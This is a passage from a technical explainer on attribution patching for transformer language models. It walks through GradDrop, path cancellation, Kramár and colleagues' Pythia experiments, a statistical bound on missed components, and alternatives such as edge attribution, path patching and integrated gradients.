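total = [0.0 for h in heads]
for dropped in range(L):
    keep = [1.0] * L
    keep[dropped] = 0.0
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(metric, clean, retain_graph=True)
    for h in heads:
        estimate = ((noise[h] - clean[h]) * grads[h]).sum(-1)
        total[h] += estimate.abs()
score = [t / (L - 1) for t in total]
```

The line that computes `estimate` is ordinary attribution patching, which Nanda also writes as one line of code, starting from the corrupted prompt. It sums over the elements of the head's output separately for each token position. This sketch runs all $L$ passes in full, so it doesn't have the saving described above.

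The separate estimates are worth storing along with their total, because the difference $\hat I(n) - \hat I_{\ell}(n)$ estimates the signed effect of all the head's paths through layer $\ell$. If a head scores 0.1 normally and 10 with layer 20 dropped, its paths through layer 20 contribute −9.9, and layer 20 is the place to look for the component that opposes the head. These differences don't generally add up to the head's indirect effect, because a path through two layers is counted in both layers' differences.

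### Average or maximum

Take the head from the earlier example, with a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 that the gradient estimates at −9.9. Suppose that the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer of a 36-layer model. Dropping this layer gives 10, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 layers gives the plain score of 0.1. The GradDrop score is

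$$\frac{10 + 34 \times 0.1}{35} \approx 0.38,$$

which is almost four times the plain score but still well below the true total effect of 1. In a 5-layer model the same head would score $(10 + 3 \times 0.1)/4$, or about 2.6, so the same error gives an overestimate in a shallow model and an underestimate in a deep one.

There is a simpler way to write this. If each indirect path goes through only one later layer, and every layer's contribution has the opposite sign to the plain score, then

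$$\hat c_{\text{GD}} = |\hat I| + \frac{|\hat I^{\text{ind}}|}{L-1}.$$

Averaging adds a share of the hidden indirect effect to the plain score, and this share shrinks as the model gets deeper. With 12 layers, the example comes out at exactly 1 by coincidence, since the formula doesn't depend on the true total effect.

An obvious alternative is to report the largest absolute estimate, which is 10 in this example regardless of depth. No published work seems to test this rule, so the comparison below rests on invented effects and arithmetic. Other head scores take a maximum over different quantities. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scores a head by its largest attribution to any single attention weight, averaged over examples. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) takes the largest gradient over pairs of tokens when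 a phrase has several tokens, because a head only needs to attend from one part of the phrase to one part of the relevant context. Each of these attention gradients is already a sum over downstream paths, so taking the largest one does not undo cancellation between those paths.

The table compares the two ways of combining the estimates for four heads in a 36-layer model. Any indirect effect goes through a single later layer.

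| Head | True total | Plain score | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct +10, indirect −9 (estimated at −9.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Direct +10, indirect −10 (estimated correctly) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 10 |
| Direct +0.5, indirect −0.3 (estimated correctly) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Direct +1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is a false negative and the second really has no total effect, yet the maximum gives both a score of 10, and the average hardly separates them. This is partly unavoidable, because the two heads have the same direct effect and their indirect estimates differ by only 1%. GradDrop can show that a low score results from large opposing terms, but not whether those terms cancel in the model or only in the estimate. To find out, we have to patch the head and measure the effect.

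GradDrop can't correct the error because it only removes terms from the linear estimate, and the remaining terms are as inaccurate as before. Zhang and Wang correct it by adding the second-order term of the expansion, which requires another backward pass. If the missing 0.9 were entirely second-order, their correction would give a score of 1. They also divide the size of this term by the plain estimate and treat a large ratio as a warning. A ratio near 1 already means that the error may be as large as the estimate, and in the example the ratio would be 9. However, the ratio can also be large for a head with a negligible effect, because the estimate in the denominator is close to zero.

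Averaging has the advantage that it barely changes most heads' scores. The third head in the table has the kind of partial compensation that studies of self-repair find in many later heads, and averaging changes its score by only 4%, while taking the maximum multiplies it by 2.5. If partial compensation is common, ranking by the maximum will be close to ranking by direct effect for many heads, and researchers will have to patch more heads to find those with large total effects.

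The maximum also depends on how the indirect effect is distributed. Suppose the −9.9 comes in equal parts through three later layers. Dropping one of them removes only −3.3, so the maximum falls from 10 to 3.4. With nine layers, it falls to 1.2. The average stays at 0.38 in both cases because the smaller increases occur in more of the estimates. A path through two layers affects the average more, since dropping either layer removes it. If the −9.9 came entirely through one such path, the average would be 0.67.

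The average seems the safer choice for a single ranking, although it may rank hidden heads too low in deep models. The maximum can be computed from the same separate estimates, so it makes sense to use it for a second ranking. A researcher could first patch the top heads by the average, then use part of the remaining budget to patch heads that only the maximum ranks highly.

### Does the average meet its own requirements?

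Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for the combined score. It shouldn't be much smaller than the plain score, it usually shouldn't be much larger, and it should be significantly larger when cancellation affects the plain score. They argue informally for each, but rely on their experiments to show that GradDrop meets them.

The concern about smaller scores is that GradDrop might create new false negatives. If dropping a layer doesn't affect a head's estimate, that term in the sum equals the plain score. Let $K$ be the set of later layers that do affect it. Even if the estimate fell to zero for every layer in $K$, the average would still be at least

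$$\frac{L-1-|K|}{L-1}\,|\hat I|.$$

In the worst case, the head has no direct effect and acts only through a chain of five layers, so dropping any of them breaks the chain. With 36 layers, the average is then 86% of the plain score. Most heads should lose less. If the effect reaches the output through five separate layers, with contributions of the same sign, the average is 97% of the plain score.

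This argument depends on $K$ being small relative to the model's depth. McGrath and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that removing one attention layer typically affects only a few later layers, though their evidence concerns whole layers in one model. The guarantee is weaker in shallow models. In a 12-layer model, a chain of five layers would leave only 55% of the plain score.

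Dropping a layer before the head just gives the plain score again. Averaging only over the later layers would reduce the dilution for heads near the end of the model, but it could also remove some of them from the ranking. For example, suppose a head in the second-to-last layer has its whole effect through the last layer. That is the only later layer to drop, and dropping it gives zero, so the head's average would be zero. The published average gives this head 34/35 of its plain score in a 36-layer model.

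Scores that are too large use up the budget for verification and can push real effects below the cutoff. No estimate with a layer dropped can exceed the sum of the absolute values of all the paths. From this, Kramár and colleagues argue that the average can be $m$ times the plain score only if there is a great deal of cancellation:

$$\sum_{s}|\hat I^{s}| \;\ge\; \frac{(L-1)\,m}{|K|}\,|\hat I|$$

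For a threefold increase in a 36-layer model with one relevant later layer, the absolute path effects must add up to at least 105 times the plain score. With five relevant layers, 21 times is enough. The paper describes increases of more than a factor of three as unlikely in general, which seems reasonable for heads with partial compensation but doesn't hold for heads whose effects nearly cancel. In the example, the absolute path effects add up to 199 times the plain score, and the average is 3.8 times the plain score.

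A large relative increase is harmless if the score remains small. The head in the table whose effects cancel exactly, for example, scores only 0.29. By the same calculation, GradDrop can do little about the complaint that total effect undervalues heads with backups. If a later layer removes $0.7x$ of a component's effect $x$, GradDrop raises the score only from $0.3x$ to $0.32x$ in a 36-layer model. If the layer compensates completely, removing all of $x$, the score rises from zero to about $0.03x$. Complete compensation may be unusual, though. When McGrath and colleagues fitted a line to the compensation after removing an attention layer, its slope was below one for every layer past the thirteenth.

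To show that GradDrop raises the score of a cancellation false negative, Kramár and colleagues assume that the head's direct effect is much larger than its total effect, and that the gradient estimates this direct effect well. They then add up the absolute changes in the estimate from dropping each later layer and divide by the size of the whole indirect estimate. Call this ratio $\alpha$. It is at least 1 if every indirect path goes through a single layer. Their lower bound on the average is

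$$\frac{\alpha}{L-1}\,|\hat I^{\text{dir}}| + \frac{L-1-2|K|-\alpha}{L-1}\,|\hat I|,$$

and this exceeds the plain score whenever

$$\alpha\,|\hat I^{\text{dir}}| > (2|K|+\alpha)\,|\hat I|.$$

The example easily satisfies the condition. With $\alpha$ and $|K|$ both equal to 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.3. The bound is 0.377, close to the actual average of 0.383.

This only compares the new score with the old one, but the head needs a score large enough to get patched. The direct effect enters the bound divided by $L-1$, so in a 36-layer model it has to be tens of times the total effect before the average approaches the right size. Still, GradDrop helps most when the paths cancel strongly, which is also when a small error can hide the head. If the direct effect is +40 and the indirect effect is −39, overestimating the indirect effect by 2.3% reduces the plain score to 0.1,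 but the average is then about 1.24. Heads with moderate cancellation benefit less, but it also takes a larger error to hide them.

### Opposing effects that disappear together

The argument about false negatives assumes a large direct effect, and many heads don't have one. GradDrop can still help if their opposing paths go through different layers. For example, if the effect is +10 through one layer and −9.9 through another, the average in a 36-layer model is 0.66. GradDrop fails if both paths go through the same layer.

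Suppose that two attention heads in one later layer read what an earlier head writes. One raises the metric by 10 and the other lowers it by 9, but the gradient estimates the second effect at −9.9. The earlier head has no direct effect, so its true total effect is 1 and its plain score is 0.1. Dropping the gradient through that later layer removes both responses and gives zero, while dropping it through any other layer except the earlier head's own gives 0.1 again. The average is 0.097 and the maximum is 0.1, so neither reveals the two large effects.

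Real models have opposing responses within a layer, such as the neurons in Pythia-160M's last MLP block that counteract the rest of the block. Dropping the gradient through the entire block would remove both influences at once. To separate them, we would have to block the gradient through individual heads or neurons. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers but 144 heads, so blocking each head and each MLP block separately would take 156 backward passes instead of 12, without reusing intermediate results.

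Splitting every layer into its attention part and its MLP part is a compromise that takes less compute, since it only doubles the number of passes. It would also solve a problem with models such as GPT-2, in which the MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in the same layer. Dropping the whole layer removes both the head's output and the MLP's response to it, so no drop can separate the head's direct effect from that response. The Pythia models that Kramár and colleagues used don't have this problem, because their attention and MLP parts both take their input from the residual stream at the start of the layer.

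### Dropping several layers at once

Single drops can also fail when two layers do the same job. Let a head have a direct effect of 10, and let each of two later layers remove 90% of whatever reaches it. The first reduces the effect to 1 and the second reduces it to 0.1. If we drop only one of them, the other still removes 90%, so the estimate is 1. Dropping both gives 10. In a 36-layer model the average over single drops is

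$$\frac{1 + 1 + 33 \times 0.1}{35} \approx 0.15,$$

so GradDrop barely changes the score, even though the direct effect is a hundred times the plain score.

The hook in the code above can block any group of layers in one backward pass if we set their entries in `keep` to zero. We can't try every group, since a model with 36 layers has more than 68 billion, but a researcher who already suspects certain layers can drop just those. For example, the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 Small are in layers 10 and 11, so one pass with both layers dropped would show how earlier heads score without any response from either head. That pass would also remove the useful responses of other heads in the two layers and give every head in them a score of zero.

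If we don't know which layer hides the effect, we can search more systematically by dropping the gradient through every layer after a chosen point, then moving that point through the model. For the head with two erasing layers after it, the estimate would be 10 with all later layers dropped, 1 once we let the gradient through the first erasing layer, and 0.1 once we let it through both. This takes about as many passes as ordinary GradDrop and shows where the effect disappears, but it would still miss opposing responses within one layer.

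When we drop the gradient through all the layers after a head, only the head's direct path to the logits remains. The resulting score is closely related to direct logit attribution, a standard technique that applies the model's final logit weights to a head's output to see which tokens it promotes. Direct logit attribution usually uses the head's whole output, which corresponds to the mask-gate score with all later layers dropped. The AtP version uses only the difference in the head's output between the two prompts.

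Direct logit attribution normally also holds the divisor of the final normalisation fixed, which takes one more stop-gradient. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model and found that freezing a normalisation divisor often makes the linear estimate worse when the patch changes the residual stream only slightly, as patching almost any single head does. Freezing the divisor helps when the old and new streams have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, which is more likely if we patch the whole residual stream.

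If we drop the gradient through every later layer, the head in the running example scores 10 again, but heads that act only through later layers score zero. Dropping the gradient through fewer layers keeps some of these indirect effects, and whether it exposes a hidden effect depends on which layers we choose.

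## What did tests of GradDrop find, and how can the remaining errors be bounded?

Calculations with invented effects can show when GradDrop would help, but not how often it is needed in real models. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared plain AtP, AtP with the QK fix, and AtP\*, which combines AtP with both the QK fix and GradDrop.

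### Components and prompts

The tests covered attention components and MLP neurons separately. Each attention head had four components at every token position: its query, key and value vectors and its output before the final matrix. Each neuron counted as one component per position. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token, and the tests compared the scores with the measured effect of patching each component in the clean run.

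Three of their tests used a single pair of prompts, and two used a larger set of pairs.

| Test | Clean prompt | Noise prompt | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Michael gives Jessica a drink | Ashley gives the drink | 1 |
| City and country | Barcelona (answer: Spain) | Beijing (answer: China) | 1 |
| Random text | A passage about a festival | An unrelated passage about rules | 1 |
| Names, many pairs | Two of six names | The same two and a third | 120 |
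| Articles | An object that takes "a", such as "boat" | An object that takes "an", such as "apple" | 100 |

Kramár and colleagues expected the first two pairs to be easy cases, because the prompts in each pair differ by one fact, which should affect a fairly specific part of the model. The random pair tests whether AtP still works when the prompts are unrelated. They used the 120 name pairs to test attention components and the 100 article pairs to test neurons. They kept the number of prompts small because finding the components a ranking misses requires patching every component, which takes a lot of compute.

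### The cost of finding the most important components

The measure they use is the total number of forward passes a method needs, including those for computing the scores, before a researcher has found the $K$ components with the largest measured effects. It assumes that the researcher will check the scores by activation patching, a step called verification. After scoring every component, the researcher patches them one at a time in descending order of absolute score. Patching a component with an inflated score wastes one forward pass. With a perfect ranking that took no passes to compute, the total would be $K$.

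A single false negative can account for most of the patches needed. Suppose we want the ten most important components, and nine are among the first 40 in the ranking but the tenth is 5,000th. Finding all ten takes 5,000 patches, while finding nine takes at most 40. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop adds 36 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 72 forward passes (or 37 if one reuses intermediate results). In this example, GradDrop saves compute overall if it moves the tenth component up by more than 72 places.

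Kramár and colleagues also compare methods across models by combining the compute needed at different values of $K$ into one figure, which gives small values of $K$ heavy weight. This puts GradDrop at a disadvantage. Plain AtP scores take about as much compute as four forward passes, so finding the single most important component takes 5 passes if it is at the top of the list, or 77 with GradDrop. For the top 1,000 components, the extra 72 passes add at most about 7%. By the combined figure, AtP\* looks worse than AtP with only the QK fix on the single prompt pairs, even though AtP\* reduced the number of false negatives in some tests.

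### What the experiments found

Even plain AtP found the important components with less compute than patching them in random order, or than three methods that patch groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective on the random prompt pair. When Kramár and colleagues required a method to find only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, the compute AtP\* needed fell enough to show that the components it had missed were a small minority.

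The detailed results for attention components are for the city pair in Pythia-12B, where the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop helped most clearly with three MLP neurons on the same pair, which had large measured effects but very low AtP scores. GradDrop moved them far up the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was responsible by computing each neuron's direct effect ratio, the absolute direct effect divided by the absolute total effect. A ratio above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one. The three neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among all neurons with any direct effect, so the total effect was larger than the direct effect for at least half of them.

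We can use these ratios to calculate how large an error would hide each neuron. If the direct and total effects have the same sign and the total is 1, the indirect effect is −4.35 for the first neuron and −11.2 for the second. To shrink the score to a tenth of the true effect, the gradient would have to overestimate the size of the indirect effect by 21% for the first neuron, but only 8% for the second. Errors of this size seem plausible for paths through nonlinear layers. Although the ratios show that the direct and indirect effects strongly oppose each other, they don't show that this caused the error.

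The third neuron has no direct effect, so we can't use its ratio to determine whether anything cancels. But GradDrop raised its score, which suggests that the neuron has opposing paths through different later layers.

Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because a component that cancellation hides on one pair usually gets a reasonable score on others. Suppose a neuron's true effect is 1 on each of 100 pairs, and cancellation reduces its score to zero on five. Its mean absolute score is still 0.95, so its rank would hardly change. Saturated attention is less sensitive than cancellation to the exact size of the change, and the QK fix remained useful on the 120 name pairs.

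Kramár and colleagues report that GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged in all their experiments. This is good evidence that GradDrop does little harm to a ranking, but weaker evidence that it is needed for attention heads, since the dramatic improvements were for neurons.

### Recommendations and limits

Their recommendations follow these results.

| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
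|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP with QK fix and GradDrop | AtP with QK fix |
| MLP neurons | AtP with QK fix and GradDrop | Plain AtP |

They also recommend running plain AtP on many prompt pairs for other components that do not feed directly into a nonlinearity. These include head outputs, so a researcher who scores only head outputs on a large set of prompts has little reason to use either correction. For whole layers, they suggest ordinary activation patching if there is enough compute, because the linear estimate may be poor and there are few components to test.

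Kramár and colleagues advise running AtP first and then verifying the top components by patching them. They accept skipping the patching in some cases where neither false positives nor false negatives are a serious concern.

Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the scores come to the true effect sizes, or how common false positives are, since verification removes them. This makes the results less useful to anyone who wants to use the scores without patching. They also did not check whether the top components match those found by hand in earlier studies. All the models came from one family, and the experiments used too few prompts to show how often cancellation occurs in ordinary text.

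On the names task, AtP\* also did noticeably worse when the researchers restored clean activations in the corrupted run (denoising) than when they damaged the clean run. Changing the metric made little difference when they damaged the clean run. They had no satisfactory explanation for the worse denoising results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the two procedures can rank the same heads very differently, but that alone doesn't explain why a linear estimate should be less accurate for one of them.

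### Later tests on other models

Gong and colleagues tested GradDrop on attention heads in their work on backup heads. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, GradDrop separated the eight known backups from other heads slightly better than AtP, scoring 0.665 to AtP's 0.650. It scored higher than AtP in each of four prompt samples, by 0.010 to 0.021. But none of the eight was among GradDrop's top eight heads. However, Kramár and colleagues did not design GradDrop to find dormant backups, which have low total effects.

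Gong and colleagues ran their second test on more models. In each of eight models, they identified four induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence of tokens that it has seen before. They then used each method to choose ten more heads and removed those ten together with the original four. They measured how much the log probability of the repeated tokens fell and divided this by the fall when the extra ten heads were chosen at random. The table compares AtP, GradDrop and a ranking by the exact effect of removing each head on its own.

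| Model | AtP | GradDrop | Single removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.80 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.41 | 4.41 | 6.56 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.62 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 7.68 | 7.68 | 8.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.36 | 22.36 | 3.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.31 | 3.52 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.11 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

GradDrop and AtP had the same result in five models, presumably because they chose the same ten heads. In Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B, removing the set GradDrop found did considerably more damage than removing AtP's. This fits the earlier evidence that GradDrop occasionally matters and rarely makes a ranking worse. But the test measures the damage from removing 14 heads together, so it doesn't directly show how well either score estimates a single head's effect.

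*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares plain attribution patching with exact patching in the language model Llama-3.1-70B. It reports a correlation of 0.983 between the estimated and measured effects of single heads. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 45 of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. The two correlations can differ this much because a few heads with large effects dominate the ordinary correlation, while the many heads with small effects count just as much in the rank correlation.

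The overlaps are reassuring for localisation, but they don't show how far down the list the missing heads were, and a head ranked 21st is much easier to recover than one ranked 2,000th. These patches replaced activations in the corrupted run with their clean means, so attribution patching can work well in the restoring direction, at least for this task and model.

Results for robot-control models vary much more. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* finds a correlation of 0.946 between attribution patching and activation patching in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 attribution patching did not estimate the size of the effects correctly. For most types of perturbation in π0.5, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Path cancellation seems unlikely to be the main cause, because opposing effects have fewer layers to pass through when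 they start from a later layer.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared a different gradient score with ablation in small transformers trained from scratch. Each model had four layers of four heads and learned either to reverse or to sort a list of numbers. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers, tested them on lists of 8 to 11, and measured how much accuracy fell after replacing a component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the gradient score and this loss of accuracy averaged 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 over ten runs for sorting, where the correlation in individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

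These correlations provide little evidence about mask gates or AtP, because Ye's score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights. It has no sign and leaves out how much the component's output would change under ablation. Path cancellation also doesn't fit the pattern well. On sorting, 17 of the 31 heads that the score ranked far too low were in the last layer, where opposing paths have very little left downstream to go through.

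On sorting, removing one of the heads that the score ranked too high reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them jointly reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one head, not with the sum of the individual losses. There were about 3.5 overvalued heads per model, so if the joint test removed all of them, adding the individual losses would predict a loss of around 11 points. The joint loss would then be about four times the prediction, which is still strong evidence of redundancy. This redundancy also means that the high gradient scores were less mistaken than single ablations suggest.

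Zhang and Wang argue more generally that AtP\* corrects for nonlinearity close to the patched component, while most of the error arises further downstream. To test this, they compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the metric as a whole. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting AtP with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

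This is a good reason not to expect the QK fix to remove errors from later layers. But Zhang and Wang's comparison uses the curvature of neurons, whereas the QK fix recomputes the attention softmax exactly, so the 750% figure doesn't measure how well the QK fix works. Their argument doesn't fit GradDrop well either, since GradDrop removes whole paths instead of correcting for curvature.

### An upper bound on what the ranking missed

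Since accuracy differs so much between models, a researcher needs some way to check a ranking without patching every component. Kramár and colleagues propose a diagnostic based on patching random sets of components. It gives an upper bound on the effect of anything that the ranking missed, at a chosen level of confidence:

1. Rank the components by AtP\* and set aside the top $K$ for individual patching.
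2. Draw a random set from the remaining components, including each with a small probability $p$. If there are many prompt pairs, draw one of them at random too.
3. Patch the whole set in one forward pass and record the change in the metric. Repeat this for $m$ random sets.
4. For each component, compute the mean change over the runs that included it, $\bar i_+$, and over the runs that did not, $\bar i_-$. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
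5. Use the variation between runs to find the largest effect that each component could plausibly have. The largest of these values is the bound for the whole group.

The method is efficient because every run provides information about every component. Its key assumption is additivity: the effect of patching a set is approximately the sum of the effects of patching its members separately. Under this assumption, the other components contribute equally on average to $\bar i_+$ and $\bar i_-$, because their inclusion is independent of the component in question. They therefore add only noise to the difference.

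The fifth step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. Ordinarily, the hypothesis that a researcher tries to reject is that there is no effect. Here it is that a component has an effect of at least $\theta$, because we want evidence that no large effect remains. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}},$$

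where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations in the two groups of runs, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of runs. If $\theta$ is many standard errors above the estimated effect, $t$ is large and we can reject an effect of that size.

For example, suppose that three components remain after we set aside the top of the ranking. We patch 2,000 random sets with $p = 0.03$, and each component happens to be in 60 of them. Let the standard deviation be 0.3 in every group. The standard error of each difference is then

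$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{60}+\frac{0.3^2}{1940}} \approx 0.039.$$

At 99% confidence, the t-distribution allows about 2.39 standard errors above the estimate, or 0.094.

| Component | Mean with it | Mean without it | Absolute difference | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The bound for the group is 0.21, which comes from component A. If an effect of 0.21 would matter, we can patch A directly or draw more sets. With four times as many runs and the same means, the standard error would halve and the bound for A would fall to about 0.17.

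We can take the largest bound without further correction for testing several components. To make a false claim about the group, we would have to reject a large effect for every component, including the one that really has it, and the chance of that is at most 1%. But having many components loosens the bound. Among 10,000 components with no effect, the largest difference due to chance would be about four standard errors. In the example, this would raise the bound to around 0.25, so a real application needs more runs.

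Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic after setting aside the top 1,024 components. In one case it identified the largest false negative fairly early. In another, which had no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The second case used many prompt pairs, where the diagnostic takes relatively little compute because each run needs only one pair, whereas patching 1,024 components individually on 120 pairs takes 122,880 forward passes.

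Additivity is never exactly true, and the resulting error depends on $p$. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact only in pairs, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar i_+-\bar i_-] = I(n) + p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'},$$

where $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra effect of patching two components together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. A small $p$ makes it unlikely that a set contains both members of an interacting pair. They tried values of 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger ones gave poorer rankings.

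The Name Movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small give a rough idea of the size of this error. Gong and colleagues found that removing the eleven heads separately reduced the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while removing them together reduced it by 1.30. If pairwise interactions explain the whole excess of 0.63, each head's interactions add up to about 0.115 on average. With $p = 0.03$, these interactions add only 0.003 to the head's estimate, compared with an average individual effect of 0.061. The effects of removing random sets of eleven heads were approximately additive. These figures are encouraging, but Gong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, and components in random sets drawn from thousands may interact in more complicated ways.

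The t-test also assumes that the mean changes are roughly normally distributed. This looked reasonable when Kramár and colleagues inspected their data. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs, as an alternative that is more reliable but requires more computation.

Even a tight bound applies only to the effect of patching one component in an otherwise clean run. A backup component can go undetected because it has little effect until something else fails. When the diagnostic draws from many prompt pairs, it also averages signed effects, so a component that raises the loss on half the pairs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half can have a bound close to zero.

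## Which other methods keep opposing paths apart?

GradDrop misses opposing effects that run through the same layer, and it doesn't make any path's estimate more accurate. Several other methods address one of these problems, either by scoring opposing paths separately or by keeping a single score for each head and trying to reduce its error. Conditional co-ablation is instead meant to find backups that have no visible effect in the clean run.

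### One score for each connection

Since every later component reads what a head adds to the residual stream, we can think of the head as having a separate connection, or edge, to each later component and to the logits. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy used in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores each edge by multiplying the change in the head's output by the gradient at the input of the receiving component $r$:

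$$\hat I(n \to r) = (n^{\text{noise}} - n^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r^{\text{in}}}$$

The edge scores add up to the head's ordinary AtP score. Take the earlier case of a head with two layers after it, where $\delta$ is the change in what the head writes, $J_1$ and $J_2$ describe the layers' responses and $g$ is the gradient at the end of the stream. The head has three edges:

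| Edge | Score | Paths it contains |
|---|---|---|
| To the logits | $g^{\top}\delta$ | The direct path |
| To the first later layer | $g^{\top}(\mathbf{1}+J_2)J_1\delta$ | Through the first layer alone, and through both |
| To the second later layer | $g^{\top}J_2\delta$ | Through the second layer alone |

Edge attribution starts from the same four-term sum as before, but it groups the paths by the first component they enter and doesn't add the groups together. A head with a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect estimated at −9.9 therefore gets two large edge scores instead of a single score of 0.1. Edge attribution also separates opposing responses from two heads in the same later layer, because the connection to each head is a separate edge.

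Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop because the backward pass combines the direct and indirect gradients before they reach the head. Edge attribution already keeps these gradients apart, so GradDrop adds less to it. GradDrop could still help when the opposing paths split further downstream. Suppose a head affects the output only through one later head, whose own output raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.9 through an MLP block. The edge between the two heads then scores 0.1, because the gradient at the receiving head combines both effects. Kramár and colleagues suggest that AtP\* may improve edge scores too, but their main experiments score individual components.

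All the gradients come from the same backward pass, so the extra computation is small. Zhang and Wang scored 32,491 edges in GPT-2 on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds, and 179,749 edges in Qwen2.5-0.5B in 5.9 seconds. Verification takes more computation, because patching every edge in GPT-2 separately would take 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts, whereas the model has only 144 heads to patch.

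The edge scores are still linear estimates. In the running example, the true indirect effect is −9, so the edge's score of −9.9 is off by 10%, which hardly matters for ranking edges. But adding the edge scores to find the head's total effect again gives 0.1, which is off by 90%.

### Measuring a chosen path

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues describe in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), replaces the linear estimate with an intervention. To measure the path from a head through one later component to the logits, we give that component the head's output from the noise prompt, recompute the component's response, and pass the new response straight to the logits. Everything off the path keeps its clean value. In the example, patching the direct path would change the metric by +10, and patching the path through the opposing layer would change it by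 −9.

The measured effects of separate paths don't have to add up to the total effect. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to the part of its input above 1, and two paths each raise its input from 0 to 0.8. Patching either path alone has no effect, but patching both raises the input to 1.6 and the neuron's response to 0.6. Linear edge scores always add up to the linear estimate of the total effect because the approximation ignores interactions like this one.

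The main drawback of path patching is that each path needs its own run. A model has far too many paths to test them all, so a researcher has to choose a few, and edge attribution is a natural way to do that. The researcher can then use path patching to check whether the opposing effects really are +10 and −9.

### Attribution graphs

Another method makes the part of the model under study linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of features, units that are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had when the model ran.

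Attribution graphs show opposing contributions as separate edges. They are computed in a substitute model with frozen attention weights, where each head takes a fixed weighted average of the value vectors, so its output is a linear function of its input. The input to each feature is then a sum of signed contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. Within the substitute model, these contributions contain no linearisation error.

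To decide which parts of the graph to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output. This measure uses unsigned weights. They take the absolute value of each edge, rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to one, and sum over paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $A$ contains the rescaled edges. Suppose feature X contributes +10 to the output directly and −9.9 through feature Y, which has no other input. The rescaled edges into the output are 0.503 from X and 0.497 from Y, and the edge from X to Y is 1. X's influence is therefore 0.503 + 0.497 × 1 = 1, although its signed effects add up to 0.1. Cancellation between paths doesn't reduce this measure, so X would have the same influence even if its effects were +10 and −10 and its net effect were zero.

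Attribution graphs are less useful for ranking attention heads because their nodes are features, and heads appear only as part of the edges between them. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. For example, if an earlier head makes a later head attend to the right name, the graph doesn't represent that effect.

### Integrated gradients along the patch

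If the aim is an accurate total effect, we don't need to separate the paths. A linear estimate goes wrong because it uses the gradient only at the clean activation, while the gradient changes as we move towards the noise activation. Integrated gradients averages it along the way:

$$I(n) = \delta^{\top}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\Big|_{n^{\text{clean}}+t\delta}\,dt$$

This holds exactly for a smooth metric if only one head's activation changes and the rest of the model responds normally. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points.

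Suppose that when we move a fraction $t$ of the way to the noise activation, the metric changes by

$$f(t) = 0.1t + 2t^2 - 1.1t^3.$$

The true effect is $f(1) = 1$, but the AtP score is only 0.1, the slope at the start. The slope is 1.275 halfway along and 0.8 at the end, and its average over the whole path is 1, which matches the true effect. The opposing terms still cancel in this average, but in the right proportions.

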